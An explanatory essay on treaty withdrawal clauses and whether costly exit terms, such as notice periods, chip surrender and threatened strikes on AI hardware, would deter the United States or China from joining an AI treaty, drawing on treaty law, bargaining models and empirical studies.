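# Would costly exit terms keep the United States or China out of an AI treaty?

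## What exit terms are and how a treaty makes leaving costly

A treaty binds only the states that agree to join it, and most treaties also let members leave. The conditions for leaving are set out in the withdrawal clause, usually a few lines near the end of the text. Researchers have begun to publish draft treaties that would limit the most powerful AI systems. Under at least one of these drafts, a state that quit would have to wait a year, give up its AI chips and live with the threat of attack if it resumed building forbidden systems. The United States leads in AI and China is second, about seven months behind according to the estimate used in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), so a treaty that lacked either country would leave a front-runner free to continue. Heavy exit terms might make promises between rivals credible, or they might keep out one or both of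 the countries the treaty most needs. No treaty that limits AI in this way exists yet, so most of the evidence has to come from other fields, such as arms control, trade and the law of the sea.

### Leaving, breaking and suspending

Withdrawal is lawful and public. A foreign minister typically sends a short letter that names a date, and no other government has to approve. The state remains bound during a notice period, after which its future duties end. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer 2005), an early full study of the subject, distinguishes withdrawal from breach, in which a state stays a member but fails to do what it promised, often in secret.

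The difference between breaching a treaty and leaving it lawfully matters most for punishment. Members can answer a breach with whatever penalties the treaty provides and, in serious cases, can stop performing their own obligations. They can do neither to a state that has left by the rules, unless the treaty was drafted to cover former members, but they can still deny it the benefits of membership or put pressure on it in other ways. A state that stops performing without meeting the exit conditions is still a member and is in breach.

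Suspension is a pause. The state keeps its membership while some or all of its duties stop for a time. Some treaties allow this through an escape clause, which lets a member set aside a particular duty temporarily. Others get a suspension they never provided for. Russia announced in 2023 that it was suspending its part in New START, the 2010 treaty with the United States that capped long-range nuclear weapons, and accused Washington of non-compliance. It never gave notice of withdrawal, and the treaty has since expired. (A reservation comes earlier still: a state declares, on joining, that a given provision will not apply to it, or will apply differently.)

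Suspension also offers a way around a strict withdrawal clause. Under general treaty law, if one member's serious breach radically changes the position of all the others, each of them may suspend the treaty for itself. A race to build advanced AI looks like that kind of situation, so if China seriously breached an AI treaty, the United States could probably stop complying without using the exit terms.

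### The default rules

Governments can write whatever exit rules they like into a treaty. If they write none, the default rules come from the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a 1969 agreement that sets general rules for treaties.

Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state leave a treaty in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, Article 56 presumes that no state may leave unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. A state that leaves on either ground must give at least twelve months' notice.

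Article 62 lets a state argue that circumstances have changed so fundamentally that the treaty should no longer bind it. The drafters made this argument hard to win. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the original circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform what they still have to do. A state also cannot rely on a change that its own breach caused.

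Finke suggests that an AI treaty might meet this test if a country outside it gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members. That looks doubtful, because the change has to be unforeseen, and people who write about AI treaties, including Finke, already discuss this possibility. A government worried about outsiders would do better to insist on an express right to leave.

States do not always follow the default rules on withdrawal. In 1997 North Korea tried to quit the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human rights treaty with no withdrawal clause. Helfer (2012), in *Terminating Treaties*, recounts that the UN's Human Rights Committee replied that no state could leave, while the UN Secretary-General took the view that North Korea needed the consent of every other party. In 2000 North Korea submitted its overdue report to the committee, as if it had never left. The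 United States, however, withdrew from a protocol on consular disputes with immediate effect, without giving twelve months' notice. China acceded to the Vienna Convention in 1997. The United States signed it in 1970 but never ratified it, so the convention's rules bind it only where they restate customary law, and Helfer leaves open whether Article 56 does.

### From mild terms to punitive ones

Express withdrawal clauses vary a good deal. Helfer went through the drafting handbooks of the UN and other organisations and sorted treaties into six types:

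1. Members may leave at any time.
2. Members may not leave for a fixed number of years.
3. Members may leave only at fixed intervals.
4. Members may leave on a single occasion, which the treaty defines by a date or an event.
5. A member leaves automatically when it ratifies a later agreement.
6. The treaty is silent, and Article 56 applies.

This list mostly covers when a state may leave. It says little about the exit cost, which is everything a state loses by leaving, whether the treaty or other states impose the loss. Ranking exit terms by cost produces a different order.

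The mildest terms delay a state's exit. Notice periods of six or twelve months are the most common, and the leaving state must meet all its obligations until the period ends. Some treaties also bar members from giving notice for a set time after the treaty takes effect. The Paris Agreement on climate change has both, with a three-year wait followed by a year's notice. Donald Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, and the exit took effect on 4 November 2020, one day after the election he lost. The United States rejoined within months under his successor. Delay can therefore postpone an exit until after the government that chose it has left office. It may matter even more for AI, because a year is longer than the lead Finke credits to the United States, and someone outside the treaty could use that year to build AI.

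A duty to give reasons makes leaving a little harder. Most withdrawal clauses don't require reasons, and a typical notice runs to two or three paragraphs. Arms control treaties are the main exception. Many of them contain a supreme-interests clause, which dates from the nuclear test ban of 1963. It allows a state to leave if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests, and it usually obliges the state to describe those events to the other members. Other governments may find this public explanation unconvincing, but they cannot overrule it. The United States used such a clause in 2002 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, its 1972 pact with the Soviet Union on missile defences.

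Some obligations outlast membership. The Vienna Convention frees a departing state from future duties "unless the treaty otherwise provides". Many bilateral investment treaties do provide otherwise, and protect existing foreign investments for ten, fifteen or twenty years after the treaty ends. The Geneva Conventions of 1949, on the treatment of people in war, instead delay the exit. A state that gives notice during a conflict remains a member until peace has been made and the prisoners and other people protected by the conventions have gone home.

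A punitive exit term takes something from the leaving state or exposes it to penalties, beyond making it wait or explain itself. The clearest example is a draft by Scher and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which would prohibit for now any AI that surpasses humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Members could buy AI chips from one another but could not sell them to outsiders, so a state that left would lose a benefit of membership, its foreign supply of chips.

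The draft would also require a leaving state to give up AI hardware it already has. During a twelve-month notice period, the state would have to transfer its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment to approved holders outside its territory or make them permanently inoperable, with officials from the treaty body overseeing the work. After it left, other members could still act against it if they had credible evidence that it was working toward superintelligence. They would normally start with measures such as sanctions. Last-resort measures include cyber sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware.

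The surrender terms go beyond anything their drafters readily found in the history of withdrawal clauses. So the harshest exit terms have almost no track record, and they can be judged only by analogy with past treaties.

### Costs that no clause imposes

Much of what a state loses by leaving a treaty, most obviously reputation, is not set out in the text. Helfer suggests that this loss can be small or large. A state that follows the exit procedure and gives its reasons indirectly shows respect for the rules, and may lose little standing. A state that abandons a major organisation or a broad package of duties may do more lasting damage to its reputation than if it had broken a single promise.

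Other states can also impose penalties that the treaty itself does not provide for. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea after its nuclear test in 2006, three years after the country announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose withdrawal clause contains no such penalty. In Helfer's view, few treaties outside trade can credibly threaten fines or sanctions, so negotiators who want to discourage exit have to rely on reputation, exclusion from benefits and pressure from outside the treaty. Finke similarly expects that, unless members of an AI agreement can physically shut down each other's chips, a great power's main reason to keep its commitments would be the damage to its reputation from breaking them.

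A punitive term therefore accounts for only part of the risk of leaving. If the United States quit an AI treaty to build superintelligence, China might well threaten American data centres whatever the treaty said. According to the commentary on the Scher draft, similar agreements often leave such threats implicit. An explicit clause adds consent in advance. Members of the treaty in that draft would agree that a measured strike on a country's AI hardware is not a provocation, and would promise not to retaliate for one. A government could accept the underlying risk and still refuse to sign such a clause.

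### Who decides in Washington and Beijing

Different people decide whether the United States joins a treaty and whether it leaves. The Constitution lets the president make a treaty only if two thirds of the senators present agree, so in a full chamber 34 senators can block one. Presidents often avoid that vote by concluding an executive agreement, either on their own authority or with ordinary majorities in both houses of Congress. Barack Obama joined the Paris Agreement without asking Congress, while the North American Free Trade Agreement was approved by an act of Congress.

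The US Constitution has no rule on leaving treaties. *Treaty Exit and Intrabranch Conflict* (Helfer 2019) reports a count in which only 43 of 190 written constitutions have one. Without a rule, American presidents have left treaties without Congress. On 15 December 1978 Jimmy Carter gave notice that the United States was ending its defence treaty with Taiwan, and opponents in Congress sued. The Supreme Court dismissed the case on 13 December 1979, two days before the exit took effect, without deciding whether Carter had the power. Helfer reads the dismissal as approval in practice, though some legal dispute remains. Even if a president can leave an agreement without Congress, the president cannot repeal the statute that Congress passed to carry it out.

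Thirty-four senators can keep the United States out of a treaty, but a president can withdraw from one alone. An executive agreement avoids the Senate vote, but a later president could probably still end it alone. Because other governments cannot count on Congress to stop a president from leaving, they have a particular reason to want costly exit terms for the United States. Senators voting on a treaty with such terms would be deciding how much to constrain every later president.

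Article 19 of China's *Law on the Procedure of the Conclusion of Treaties* (1990), in the text on the Ministry of Foreign Affairs site, requires withdrawal from a treaty to follow the same procedure that China used to conclude it. The State Council, which is the central government, concludes treaties with foreign states. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which acts for the legislature between its annual sessions, decides whether to ratify or abrogate treaties and important agreements. If the Standing Committee ratified an AI treaty, it would also have to approve leaving.

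The committee uses these powers routinely. In June 2025, it ratified the convention that sets up the International Organization for Mediation (NPC Observer, 2025). The 1990 law also looks settled for now, because the NPC Standing Committee's legislative plan for the year, *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026), lists no revision of it.

A Chinese leader would probably find it easier to leave a treaty than an American president would, even though the formal rules make it harder. Helfer expects the executive in an authoritarian state to make these decisions whatever the constitution provides, and the Standing Committee's own plan places its legislative work under the centralised leadership of the Communist Party. Nobody in Beijing can block a treaty as those 34 senators can. If exit terms kept China out of an AI treaty, it would be because the leadership itself objected, long before any vote on ratification.

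## Why costly exit might attract a state or keep it out

Costly exit terms make it harder for every state that signs a treaty to leave it. The argument for such terms is mostly that they keep a government's rivals in the treaty, while the argument against them is mostly that they limit the government's own freedom to change course.

### The credibility argument

The case for costly exit starts from the claim that members leave a treaty when they gain more by leaving than by staying. Suppose the United States and China had both agreed to stop building more powerful AI. If researchers in either country then found a much cheaper way to build it, their government might value a lead over the other country above the treaty and give notice that it was withdrawing.

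Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes argue that states mostly keep their promises without any threat of punishment, and that violations tend to come from vague wording, weak administration or events outside a government's control. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, reply that the record looks good because most treaties demand little. They compare it to a school orchestra that loses three quarters of its rehearsals but makes no more mistakes than before, which may have simply switched to easier pieces. They define a treaty's depth as how far it requires states to depart from what they would otherwise have done. A halt to more powerful AI would be very deep for the United States and China, so good behaviour under shallow treaties is weak evidence that they would comply with one.

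Helfer notes that a state that wants to cooperate has less reason to invest in a treaty if others may soon quit. Under an AI treaty, a government that doubted its partner would probably keep chips and research teams in reserve. Those reserves would make its own exit easier, and the partner would notice. Distrust can also prevent talks from starting, because, as Fearon (1998) points out in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, states have no reason to bargain seriously over a deal they expect to collapse.

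A government can protect itself by monitoring its partner instead of demanding costly exit terms. In Fearon's model, an agreement is easier to enforce when states detect defection sooner, because a defector has less time to gain before the others respond. A notice period gives similar warning of a lawful exit, so partners might need no further protection. Warning helps less if the leaving state has prepared in secret, or if a short head start is enough to win.

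The argument's final claim, that an exit cost removes the temptation to leave, can be true only if the cost exceeds the gain from leaving and somebody will really impose it. A government that expected to build superintelligence first might see an enormous gain in leaving an AI treaty. Some exit costs also require the departing state's cooperation. For example, inspectors cannot oversee the surrender of a country's chips if its government refuses to let them in.

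Even a flat ban on leaving does not always keep states in. In the 1950s the Soviet Union and eight of its allies quit the World Health Organization, whose constitution had no withdrawal clause. They came back within a few years and accepted the polite fiction that they had only paused their participation. Helfer takes such episodes as a sign that banning exit may not be the best way to keep states cooperating. A state that left an AI treaty might return too late, since a few years outside could be long enough to build the forbidden system.

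A state may also stay in a treaty and cheat if leaving is too hard. Helfer warns that very strict exit terms can lead to widespread violations if the treaty turns out to be more burdensome than its members expected. For an AI treaty, that could be worse than open withdrawal, because the other members would keep limiting their AI development while one of them secretly continued its own.

Another objection to costly exit is that some departures are worth allowing. Morrison (1994), in *Efficient Breach of International Agreements*, discusses the economists' idea that the rules should let a party break an agreement when the benefits of doing so exceed the costs of complying. An AI treaty might turn out to ban systems that were harmless and very useful, and it would then make little sense to hold members to it however much they lost by complying. In contract law, though, the idea depends on the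 party that breaks the contract paying damages. That supports costly exit rather than free exit, and nobody could pay damages for an AI catastrophe.

### The participation argument

The case against costly exit is that a government signing an AI treaty in 2027 could not know whether the treaty would still suit it in 2032. A country outside the treaty might catch up, or the science might change. Helfer compares a withdrawal clause to an insurance policy because it lets a state drop its commitments if cooperation benefits it less than it hoped.

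A treaty can also protect its members by expiring after a fixed term, containing an escape clause, or including a procedure for amending the rules. Helfer explains in *Flexibility in International Agreements* that drafters can choose among these tools, and that a treaty that is flexible in one respect needs less flexibility in another. So a state might accept costly exit from a treaty that lasted only five years. An amendment procedure would reassure it less, because amendments usually need the agreement of other members, and the state may be worried about those same members.

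An exit cost may lower the value of joining. Helfer expects more states to ratify a treaty that they can leave, all else being equal. According to *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020), the drafters of Article 50, the European Union's withdrawal clause, wanted to offer a similar reassurance by making clear that membership was voluntary and that the Union was not turning into a superstate.

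Costly exit terms also take away a member's leverage. A member that can leave easily can threaten to do so unless the others change the rules, as the United States did at the International Labour Organization and UNESCO in the 1970s and 1980s. A powerful state would lose more leverage than a small one, because the other members care more about whether it stays.

However, a clause that makes it harder for a state to leave also discourages its partners from leaving, which makes the treaty worth more. A government that is sure it will never want to leave gives up nothing by accepting such a clause. It may even welcome harsh terms because, as Helfer observes, a strict clause weeds out states with little intention of complying. This screening is useful only if the treaty can do without the states it excludes, and an AI treaty could not do without the United States or China.

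The last claim is that a state with a tolerable alternative to the treaty will stay out. If the United States expected to remain ahead in AI without one, it could turn down terms that a weaker country would have to accept.

How tolerable a government would find staying out of the treaty depends partly on other governments. If the United States refused to join, China would probably refuse too, and the two would be in an AI race. Members could also put outsiders at a disadvantage, for example by selling AI chips only to one another, as the Scher draft proposes. Beliefs about the danger of AI matter at least as much. A government that thinks an AI race could end in catastrophe might accept severe exit terms because it has no tolerable alternative, while one that expects to win the race safely might reject even mild terms.

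### A worked example

An invented example shows how the two arguments can both be right. Suppose a treaty is worth 20 to a state as long as things go well. There is a chance, p, that events will make staying worth −100. In that case the state leaves and pays an exit cost, E. There is also a chance, q, that its partner deserts, which costs the state 60. The value of joining is then:

Value = (1 − p) × 20 − p × E − q × 60

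When exit is free (E = 0), the partner has a 20% chance of deserting. Costly exit (E = 50) makes the partner less tempted to desert, so the chance falls to 5%.

| Chance that the state will need to leave (p) | Value with free exit | Value with costly exit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 10 |
| 18% | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| 30% | 2 | −4 |

Costly exit lowers the state's expected loss from desertion by 9, from 12 to 3. At p = 10%, the state's own expected exit cost is 5, so it gains 4 overall. At p = 30%, its expected exit cost is 15, so it loses 6 overall. The expected exit cost reaches 9 at p = 18%, and above that the state does better with free exit.

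A state that prefers free exit may still sign a treaty with costly exit. If staying out is worth zero, the state gains from a treaty with costly exit as long as p is below about 24%, and from one with free exit as long as p is below 40%. When p is between 18% and 24%, it would argue for free exit but could still sign a treaty with costly exit. The exit terms would keep it out of a treaty it would otherwise have joined only when p is between 24% and 40%.

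The result changes if staying out is worth something. If it is worth 6, the state will join a treaty with free exit only if p is below 10%, but it will join the one with costly exit if p is below about 16%. A state with a good alternative needs a very valuable treaty, and a treaty that its partner has a one in five chance of leaving is not valuable enough. In this example, a good alternative makes the state harder to attract, but it does not make free exit better at attracting it. That weakens the last claim of the participation argument.

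The most important assumption is how strongly the exit cost deters the partner. If it cut the partner's chance of leaving only to 15%, the saving would be 3 instead of 9, and costly exit would help only a state whose own chance of leaving was below 6%. If the partner were so tempted to leave that the cost made no difference, as could well happen in an AI treaty, costly exit would only hurt the state.

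The example also leaves out a good deal:

- It treats p and q as unrelated. One breakthrough in AI might tempt both countries to leave at the same moment.
- It looks at only one state. A treaty that needs both the United States and China depends on whichever is more doubtful about joining.
- It assumes that the state either stays and complies or leaves lawfully. A real state could cheat.
- It assumes that officials know p. If they thought it might be anywhere from 10% to 30%, they could not tell whether costly exit would help them or hurt them.
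- It fixes the value of the treaty at 20, whatever the exit terms. In practice, governments may promise more or less depending on how easily they can get out.

### Does easy exit permit deeper commitments?

Helfer suggests that governments may promise more if they can leave. This benefit, like the larger number of members, comes before ratification. The losses come afterwards, when members leave for convenience, or threaten to, and their partners invest less in making the treaty work. Negotiators therefore need exit terms lenient enough to get a deal but strict enough to keep it, and Helfer doubts that they can identify those terms with any precision.

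A mathematical model supports the opposite conclusion. *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* (Richardson and Stähler, 2019) describes two countries that cooperate over two periods. Each government agrees to give some weight to the other country's welfare when it sets policy. Full cooperation would mean giving both countries' welfare equal weight. Both governments know what cooperation is worth in the first period, but political conditions may change by the second, when either can withdraw.

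In this model, the possibility of exit lowers the best initial level of cooperation. A government leaves when it feels it has given up too much control, so a deeper agreement is more likely to break. The two governments protect the agreement by asking less of each other. Full cooperation is never best, but neither is an agreement so shallow that nobody would leave, because it would lose too much of the benefit. When the risk of exit is already large, however, more uncertainty about the world can lead the two countries to cooperate more.

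Helfer's question is partly different from Richardson and Stähler's. Helfer asks what governments will agree to when each wants a way out for itself, while Richardson and Stähler ask how much cooperation is wise when the other side can also leave. A government could sensibly promise a lot because it can leave, and then find the other side's promise worth less because the other side can leave too. If so, easy exit may produce treaties that demand a lot on paper but that members do not rely on. An AI treaty is meant to let each side stop preparing for a race, so it would achieve little if nobody relied on it.

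Downs and colleagues give another reason to doubt that depth and easy exit go together. In their example, two countries each start with tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them. If one cheats, the other punishes it by returning to high tariffs for a time. Two periods of punishment are enough to deter cheating on a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5%. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, because the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from the treaty. Even the threat of permanent punishment can sustain a cut of only about 37% at most.

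This example is about breaking a treaty rather than lawfully leaving it, but the two are connected. If a state would lose more by breaking a treaty than by leaving it, it can give notice, wait and leave once it no longer wants to comply. If leaving has few consequences, this limits how much even severe penalties in a deep treaty can deter cheating, except during the notice period.

The history of arms control gives this view some support. Downs and colleagues point out that the first Strategic Arms Limitation agreement, in 1972, froze the number of American and Soviet land-based missile launchers at about the existing level, and that the second agreement let both sides add warheads. Neither treaty had or needed much enforcement. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was far more ambitious, and states broke it repeatedly, Japan on a large scale. The United States failed to detect most of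 the violations.

The treaties from the end of the Cold War fit less well. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty eliminated a class of missiles but had no provisions for punishing violations. Downs and colleagues answer that such agreements may have been shallower than they appear, because the Soviet system was collapsing and the country would have built fewer weapons anyway. This explanation fits the agreements of the early 1990s better than the missile treaty, which was signed in 1987, four years before the Soviet Union broke up. So deep arms control is possible without formal punishment, but it seems to be rare.

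### An escape should cost something, but not too much

If free exit makes promises weak and very costly exit makes them dangerous to give, moderately costly exit may work better. In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, Rosendorff and Milner (2001) look for this middle level in trade agreements, though they study escape clauses rather than withdrawal clauses.

In their model, two governments have agreed to keep tariffs low, but each faces pressure from its own industries. The pressure varies unpredictably from period to period. When it is weak, the government keeps tariffs low. When it is stronger, the government may use the escape clause, which lets it raise tariffs for one period, pay a penalty and then go back to cooperating, or it may quit the agreement for good.

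Which of these happens depends on the size of the penalty. If it is very small, governments use the escape clause all the time and the agreement achieves little. If it is too large, they never use the clause, and they comply only until a severe shock makes the agreement collapse. The penalty is too large above the point where a government would be indifferent between accepting the penalty and returning, or quitting forever. This limit is lower for governments that care less about the future. If the penalty is below the limit, the agreement survives every shock.

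Trade practice fits the model fairly well. From 1950 to 1994, governments used the main escape clause of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade only about 150 times. It required them to compensate the countries they hurt or face retaliation. They used the less demanding rules against dumping (selling exports at unfairly low prices) more than 2,000 times from 1970 on. Negotiators later eased the terms of the escape clause, partly to draw governments back to it. When one way out is too demanding, states look for an easier one, which in an AI treaty might be suspension over an alleged breach.

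The lesson applies only partly to withdrawal, because an exit cost is harder to collect than an escape penalty of the same size. A government that uses an escape clause wants to remain a member, so it pays the penalty willingly, and an international body need only confirm to the other members that it has paid. A government that is leaving for good has much less reason to pay, and the other members may have to force it.

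Escape clauses could also do more damage in an AI treaty than in a trade agreement. A country can reverse a temporary tariff increase, but if it suspends a ban on superintelligence for a year, it may have built one by the time it returns. Rosendorff and Milner note that arms control treaties have often lacked escape clauses, and suggest that leaders face fewer sudden domestic pressures over weapons than over trade. AI looks more like trade in this respect, because large companies have a lot of money at stake. An AI treaty might therefore need the flexibility of a trade agreement even though that flexibility could be too dangerous to allow.

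China and the United States may also want different exit penalties. Rosendorff and Milner expect a state that can absorb shocks, or resist its own lobbies, to prefer a higher penalty. They also think elected leaders may be more exposed to sudden pressure. If so, Beijing might accept a high exit penalty more easily than Washington would. This is only a suggestion, because their model covers two identical countries and they leave unequal ones for later work.

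### Longer commitments and harder bargaining

Even if both countries wanted a treaty that was costly to leave, they would still have to agree on its terms. Fearon shows why a lasting commitment can make agreement harder. In his model, two states choose between two deals. Both deals are better than none, but each state prefers a different one. They hold out until one gives in, and then they have to enforce the deal.

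The more the states care about the future, the easier the deal is to enforce, because the threat of losing later cooperation carries more weight. But the better deal is also worth more to whoever wins it, so both hold out longer. If the dispute is not settled at once, the average wait is:

Wait = (x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

Here x − y is the gap between the two deals, r is the rate at which the states discount the future, and c₁ and c₂ are what each state loses per year without a deal. With a gap of 1, yearly losses of 5 each and a discount rate of 10%, the average wait is one year. If the discount rate falls to 5%, the wait doubles to two years. If the yearly losses instead double to 10 each, the wait falls to six months.

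Exit costs do not appear in this formula, but they should have the same effect as patience. If an AI treaty's terms were going to hold for decades, both countries would bargain harder over how many chips each could keep and who would run the inspections. Getting the better initial terms would matter less if the treaty were easy to leave. Rosendorff and Milner make a similar point about escape clauses. They add that when nobody knows who will need the clause later, both sides have less reason to dispute the terms now.

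Fearon's result concerns delay, and it does not always hold. When states can offer compromises and know each other's real limits, simple bargaining models predict immediate agreement. When they are unsure of each other's limits, long standoffs become possible again, because a state can hold out to show that it can manage without a deal. The United States and China would have good reason to hide their limits. But the formula suggests that they would settle sooner if both thought going without a treaty was very dangerous. The dangers of an AI race could matter more than the length of the commitment.

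Meyer (2010) argues that a state that expects its bargaining power to grow gives something up when it accepts a costly exit, because being able to leave easily would let it come back later and demand better terms. So before joining, it will often ask for an easier exit or a larger share of the benefits. In an AI treaty, a larger share might mean more chips, more influence over the treaty body or better access to whatever AI remained legal.

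China looks like the obvious rising state if it expects to close the gap in AI. Meyer's theory then predicts that China would resist costly exit unless the United States offered it a better deal in return. But American officials might think that their country's power would soon grow, particularly if they expected AI to speed up AI research and widen their lead. If both governments expected to rise, both would want easy exit or a larger share, but only one could get the larger share.

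Meyer also uses the theory to help explain why weak agreements often develop into stricter ones. A state that has stopped gaining power has less to lose by binding itself. The United States and China could therefore begin with a treaty that was easy to leave and add costly exit terms once the balance of power between them had stabilized. The first version would have to survive the years when leaving was both easy and most tempting.

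## What studies of many treaties have found

In theory, costly exit terms could either attract states to a treaty or put them off. Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020) come closest to testing this directly in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*. They recorded how much notice a member must give before leaving each of 619 environmental agreements open to three or more states. Then they looked at which of these agreements states signed between 2004 and 2014.

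### Long notice and penalties

About 34% of the agreements require exactly 12 months' notice. Just over a quarter require less, and about 36% give no period. About 2%, roughly a dozen agreements, require more than 12 months.

The odds that a state would sign one of those few agreements were almost 11 times the odds for an otherwise similar agreement with 12 months' notice. In a second version of the model, they were 7.6 times as high.

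Penalties had the opposite effect. Some agreements let members respond to violations by imposing sanctions, suspending the agreement or revoking membership. The coefficient for these provisions was −1.916. Coefficients in this kind of model are logarithms, so the provisions multiply the odds of signing by e^−1.916, or about 0.15, a fall of 85%. Suppose a state had a 20% chance of signing an agreement with 12 months' notice and no penalties. By these estimates, longer notice would raise the chance to about 73%, while adding penalties instead would cut it to under 4%.

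This is useful because the theories tend to treat exit cost as a single quantity, and here delay and punishment have different effects. A long notice period protects a member against other members leaving suddenly and places little burden on it. Peacock and colleagues remark that 24 months' notice is hardly more burdensome to accept than 12. A penalty could do serious harm to a state that was already struggling to comply.

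The results for the previous decade are much less clear. Each number in the table is the factor by which a feature multiplies the odds of joining. For notice periods, the baseline is 12 months.

| Feature of the agreement | Signing, 2004–2014 | Signing, 1994–2004 | Ratification, 2004–2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 12 months' notice | 10.7 | 0.02 | 2.8 |
| Less than 12 months' notice | 0.16 | No clear effect | 0.63 |
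| Penalties for violations | 0.15 | No clear effect | 0.30 |
| Each extra point for flexibility inside the treaty (scale of 0 to 3) | 2.1 | 0.52 | 1.2 |

Between 1994 and 2004, long notice periods for withdrawal seem to have deterred states very strongly from joining, and penalties made no measurable difference. Peacock and colleagues conclude that the effect of long notice changed over time. That is possible, but with about a dozen such agreements, the estimates may simply reflect how popular a few of the treaties were. The study is a January 2020 draft that no journal seems to have published.

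In both decades, however, states were more likely to sign agreements with more specific environmental obligations, such as limits on emissions. Specific obligations are not always deep, but the finding does not support the idea that states sign only vague promises.

### Why this cannot settle the AI case

The penalties in this study are for breaking a treaty, and none of its measures covers a penalty for leaving one, such as having to surrender chips. States might dislike exit penalties even more, because leaving lawfully avoids many penalties for breach but not a penalty for exit. Nobody has tested this on environmental agreements, which hardly ever contain exit penalties.

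The study also covers about 210 states and gives each one's decisions the same weight, so the United States and China barely affect the averages. National power, measured by factors such as population, steel production and military spending, had no clear effect on signing between 2004 and 2014, though it seemed to affect ratification. But these results concern whether powerful states join more agreements in general, not whether they react differently from weak states to a penalty or a long notice period, which is the relevant question for an AI treaty.

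Signing is also a weak test of participation, because a government can sign a treaty and never ratify it. The stakes are different too, because a state that regrets joining an AI treaty could fear for its security during the notice period, whereas a state waiting to leave a fisheries agreement may lose some fish.

### Who asks for a long lock-in

The expectation that long notice would attract members came from *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010). Peacock and colleagues report that Koremenos and Nau studied 86 agreements, 24 of them environmental, and found longer notice periods where there was an enforcement problem, meaning that members would gain by defecting while others cooperated. Waiting periods, during which nobody may give notice, were associated with a commitment problem, meaning that the plan that suits a government today may not suit it later, perhaps because its supporters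 have changed. Helfer (2019), in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*, cites the same pattern from a later book by Koremenos.

An AI treaty would have both problems. Each country would be tempted to race ahead while the other held back, and an American president could promise restraint that the next one regretted. If negotiators followed past practice, they would include a long notice period and a waiting period. But these studies describe the terms of treaties that states concluded, so they show which terms drafters thought necessary but not which countries those terms kept out.

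Countries seem to accept being locked into a treaty for longer when they distrust their partner. In *Never Let Me Go*, Huikuri and Shim (2024) calculated how long each of 2,536 bilateral investment treaties would stay in force if a member gave notice the day after ratification. When the investing country was a democracy, the lock-in was longer the less democratic the receiving country was. They found no such pattern when the investing country was an autocracy. Their explanation is that democracies usually want an easy exit because they expect their own policies to change, but will accept a longer lock-in to bind a partner they do not trust.

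On that reasoning, Washington might want to lock China in for a long time, even though the same terms would bind the United States. But the countries sending investment usually had more bargaining power in these negotiations. Neither Washington nor Beijing could count on that advantage in talks about AI.

International organisations are also more likely to have a withdrawal clause when members can be outvoted, since those members have more reason to want a way out. In *Insuring the weak*, Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans looked at 264 international organisations founded since 1944. They found a withdrawal clause in 41% of those that decide unanimously, 57% of those with majority voting and 77% of those that give some members more votes than others. Morin, Tremblay-Auger and Peacock (2021) studied 2,090 environmental agreements in *Design Trade-Offs Under Power Asymmetry* and similarly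 found that escape and withdrawal clauses are more likely when very unequal states set up a joint decision-making body.

Founders choose voting rules and exit rules together, so Daßler and colleagues do not claim that one causes the other. Still, the pattern suggests that the United States and China might accept more costly exit terms in an AI treaty if each could veto changes to the treaty's rules.

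States also favour familiar terms. In Peacock and colleagues' data, a state that had signed four agreements with a given notice period had about twice the odds of signing another as a state that had signed one. They cite Copelovitch and Putnam's *Design in Context* (2014) among studies showing that earlier cooperation between states shapes the design of their new treaties. The United States and China have no bilateral arms limitation treaty to copy, and neither has a familiar model for surrendering chips. However, Peacock and colleagues expect familiarity to matter less when the stakes are high, because officials then study the terms more closely.

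### Punishment that the text leaves out

If treaties with penalties are less popular, drafters may prefer to leave the penalties unwritten. Koremenos (2012) studied this in *What's Left Out and Why?*, using a random sample of 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. A third of them provide for some form of punishment, including 46% of the economic agreements but only 17% of the security agreements. The security figure includes treaties that merely let a member complain to the UN Security Council.

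Koremenos first estimated when a treaty should contain punishment provisions. An enforcement problem raised the probability by about 30 percentage points on average, and a commitment problem raised it by about 42. Koremenos then identified 14 treaties that should have had punishment provisions, according to the model, but did not. Half concerned human rights, and one was a treaty on collective security.

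Koremenos suggests that states may have deliberately left punishment out of such treaties, on the understanding that it could still happen. The main example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has no formal punishment provisions even though its members could gain a great deal by cheating. Another is the convention against financing terrorism. It does not mention the Security Council, but the Council later passed a resolution that in effect enforces it.

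Some of the 14 treaties may lack punishment provisions because a government would not accept punishment in any form. The method cannot distinguish these treaties from ones that rely on an unwritten understanding about punishment. Koremenos presents the 14 as candidates for closer study, which seems right.

The 14 treaties tended to bring together more dissimilar political systems, on two of the three measures of democracy that Koremenos tried. A treaty between the United States and China would fit that pattern. American membership made no significant difference to whether a treaty left out expected punishments, so the sample gives little reason to think that the United States always insists on leaving them out.

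A researcher who codes only a treaty's clauses will miss any unwritten punishment for leaving, so countries could face very different consequences for leaving two treaties that look identical in the data.

### How often states leave

Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications, or about one withdrawal for every 21 ratifications. From 1975 on, withdrawals averaged one every ten days. Yet only 191 of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, or 3.5%, had ever lost a member this way, so a few treaties had evidently turned out badly for many states.

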